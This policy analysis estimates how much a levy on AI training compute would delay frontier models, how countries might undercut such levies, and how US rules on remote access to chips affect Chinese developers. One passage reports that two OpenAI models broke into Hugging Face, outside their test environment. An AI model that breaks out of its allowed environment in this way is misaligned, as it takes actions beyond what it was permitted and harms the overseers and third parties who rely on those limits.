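Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a levy cuts that compute by a fraction c, and compute then keeps growing by a factor of g each year. Developers reach any given scale later by this many years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

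ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

A 20% cut at fivefold growth gives 0.14 years, or 51 days. The delay is longer if compute grows more slowly.

| Cut in training compute | Delay at 5-fold yearly growth | At 3.6-fold | At 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 6.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 90% | 17 months | 22 months | 30 months |

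Growth could well slow. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to roughly 3.6-fold. The last column uses the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which training compute can't outpace forever.

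The calculation assumes that the levy applies to every developer, takes effect at once and reduces compute by the same proportion every year. The delay would then stay constant, with developers 51 days late in both 2027 and 2030. If the levy instead slowed growth from 5-fold to 4.5-fold a year, the delay would lengthen by about 26 days every year.

The formula gives the delay in reaching a certain amount of compute, which is longer than the delay in reaching a certain level of ability because better software reduces the compute needed. If software improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a 20% cut in compute would delay that ability by about 35 days. However, a levy could also slow software improvements, because researchers need compute for experiments.

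Cutting training compute by 20% would take a heavy levy. If developers kept their training budgets fixed, the price of compute would have to rise by 25%. A levy of 20% of data-centre revenue would raise it that much if suppliers passed on the full amount. On the same assumption, the 10% levy that Senator Gallego proposes would delay training by about 24 days. In the hypothetical data centre, an electricity levy of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would add 2.4% to a chip's $2 hourly rent and delay training by about five days.

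Undercutting would shorten even these delays. If governments halved a 20% levy to keep their data centres, they would cut the 51-day delay by 27 days. If one country with enough capacity charged no levy, the whole delay could disappear, because the frontier depends on the largest training runs rather than the world's total compute. A leading developer with a big enough site there would lose no time, even if all its competitors kept paying the levy elsewhere.

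That developer would need to have the site already. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so nobody would build one abroad to avoid a 51-day delay. The levy would influence later training runs more, because developers are choosing the sites for those now.

A government could instead charge only the largest training runs, at a much higher rate. If developers' budgets were fixed, a levy that doubled the price of training would halve the compute they used and delay training runs of a given size by about five months. It would not make AI more expensive for a hospital that uses a finished model. But the levy would fall on the kind of compute that is physically easiest to move, so one country acting alone would find it hard to sustain.

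### Records and regulators' budgets

A tax office can't collect a levy without knowing who owes it. A levy on chips requires a list of owners and their chips, and a levy on electricity requires a list of data centres and how much they consume. Sastry and colleagues include mandatory reports of training compute and an international chip registry among the possible tools of compute governance. Tax returns could supply some of the information for both tools, with audits and penalties to discourage false returns.

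Lower rates would do little harm to these records. A company that owes 0.1% files much the same return as one that owes 10%, and a government could require a return even when no tax is due. A government would lose records if the chips went abroad, or if it competed by exempting whole groups of data centres. Alberta's levy, for example, starts at 75 megawatts. A data centre just below that size could hold nearly 50,000 chips like those in the earlier example, enough to pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about six days.

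Even complete tax records would leave out much of what a regulator needs. A chip count puts an upper limit on how much training a company could do, but doesn't show what it is training. If a company rents out its chips, its tax return may not name the developer using them. Tax offices in many countries must also keep returns confidential.

A government can also require reports without charging a levy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

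Undercutting poses the least threat to a levy that only pays for regulators. A levy large enough to cover the AI budget request of NIST, the US standards agency, would add only about 0.03% to the cost of renting an H100 at $2 an hour. Virginia's electricity tax can raise about eight times what NIST requested, but the money goes to the state's general budget. Whether regulators get enough money therefore depends more on legislators' priorities than on tax competition.

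European regulators seem to lack capacity for reasons unrelated to undercutting. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement depends partly on member states giving their national authorities enough resources. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

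In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A levy could pay for more inspectors, but a record of how many chips OpenAI held would not have revealed the break-in.

A regulator funded by a levy on local data centres would have a reason to be lenient, because it would lose part of its budget if a strict rule drove a data centre abroad. A country with many AI users but few data centres would also collect very little from such a levy. Funding oversight from general taxes, or from a use-based levy, avoids both problems.

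### Chinese training in foreign data centres

The strongest evidence that AI training moves when policy makes it harder in one place comes from China. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them legally in other countries.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that demand for the chips then fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of Malaysia's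 growth to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and other Chinese firms. Some of the imported chips probably went on to China illegally, so import figures overstate how much computing moved.

The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that some Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is based in Beijing but rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It could send its training abroad without moving its headquarters or building anything.

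On 19 November 2026 a new US rule restricted this practice. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in *any* country if the data centre provides more compute than about 750 H100s to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and other restricted countries. Linked data centres count as one. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, so they provide far too little compute to train a frontier model.

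The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. A foreign data centre that starts using them for such a customer needs permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case.

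A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). By the formula above, a six-month delay at fivefold growth corresponds to losing 55% of training compute, which would be a far larger effect than that of any levy now before Congress.

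The forecast is for a complete cut-off, which may not happen, and the rule had been in force for little more than a week. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate because American developers have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Their defences have slowed Moonshot and are part of the reason Zhipu's next flagship model is late.

Moonshot has stepped up its search for compute in Europe, and it reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Asian data centres now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A customer that rents compute can look for it in another country within weeks, without moving any chips.

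A ban pushes developers abroad much more strongly than a levy does. Suppose a developer can train a model for $100 million at home or $115 million abroad, and expects the model to earn $300 million. A 10% levy at home would add $10 million, which is less than the extra $15 million for training abroad, so the developer would stay. Only a levy above 15% would make it leave. If a ban made training at home impossible, the developer would gain by going abroad as long as training there cost less than $300 million.

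Real Chinese developers could also train at home on weaker chips, so a ban costs them less than in this example, but still far more than a levy of a few per cent would. Their experience shows that companies can train models abroad on a large scale, but it is a poor guide to how many would do so to avoid an ordinary tax. The Chinese government also couldn't bring the training back by cutting a tax rate, because another country had imposed the restriction.

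### Whether regulation drives developers away

AI companies have often warned that regulation will send development elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. US Vice-President JD Vance told a Paris summit in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the reasoning behind such warnings. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if regulation slows development substantially, and if being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

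Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He also cites a 2017 review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. He concludes that if every country drops its safeguards, rivals will soon have the same dangerous technology and nobody will be protected from it.

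His point about short-lived leads looks weaker now than in 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the leading Chinese model at 47 points on an index where the best American one scores 65, and reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, from three to six. But nine months is still a short lead, and American chip restrictions probably explain part of it, so the lead isn't evidence that weaker safety rules helped American companies.

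Abiri's argument about investment is also not conclusive. Large, rich markets attract investment and tend to have more regulation, so high investment and heavy regulation can occur together even if regulation discourages some investors. The argument also applies less well to levies than to safety rules. A clear safety standard may reduce a company's uncertainty about its legal liability, which could be worth more than the cost of complying. A tax on chips gives the company that pays it no comparable benefit.

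The companies' warnings also have a mixed record. OpenAI still operates in the EU, and in 2026 it was among more than 180 organisations that signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. However, a threat can succeed without the company leaving. If legislators soften a law because they fear losing an important developer, the developer's later decision to stay doesn't show that the original law would have been harmless.

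Both sides also tend to overlook that a company can move its computers without leaving a market. OpenAI can train a model in Texas and sell it in Paris. High taxes on European data centres might persuade it to train elsewhere, but it would lose European revenue only if it stopped selling in Europe.

### Rules that still apply after a move

A developer that moves its servers escapes only the rules that depend on where the servers are.

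| What the rule depends on | Example | What a developer has to do to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the servers | Virginia's electricity tax | Use servers elsewhere |
| Location of the customers | The EU's AI Act | Stop offering the model in the EU |
| The company's home country | American limits on firms with Chinese parents | Change its ultimate ownership and headquarters |
| Supply of chips | American chip licences | Use chips outside American control |

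The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Suppose compliance costs a company $50 million a year and its European sales earn $500 million a year in profit before that cost. Moving its servers would not lower the compliance cost, and leaving the market would lose it $450 million a year. The company could still delay a model's European release. The Act's rules on general-purpose models also would not apply to a model it used only for its own research in another country.

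Rules based on a company's home country apply wherever its computing takes place. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even outside China. The November rule extends this requirement to rented compute. It also covers a data centre's other customers if they train models for restricted companies or supply models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

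Chip suppliers have to find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the US government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This produces a record of who uses the chips, which a levy on their owners might not.

The American government can also put pressure on host countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. A country that tried to attract data centres by asking few questions about their customers would risk losing its supply of chips, but it could offer them a low tax without facing that penalty.

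The rule's legal basis is uncertain, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. If a court decided that BIS still lacked that authority, Chinese developers might be able to rent large amounts of foreign compute again.

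Licences, like a charge on chips, give other countries a reason to make their own chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether those processors can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, but says China could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. American licences would then have less influence over Chinese AI training.

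The November rule restricts who can use the chips but does not require anyone to test a model for safety. The United States could add safety conditions to its export licences, such as notice of training runs above a threshold. The conditions would apply even in countries with no compute levy, as long as the data centres there needed American chips. But export licences don't cover data centres inside the United States, where most AI compute is, so Congress or the states would need to pass a separate law for those.
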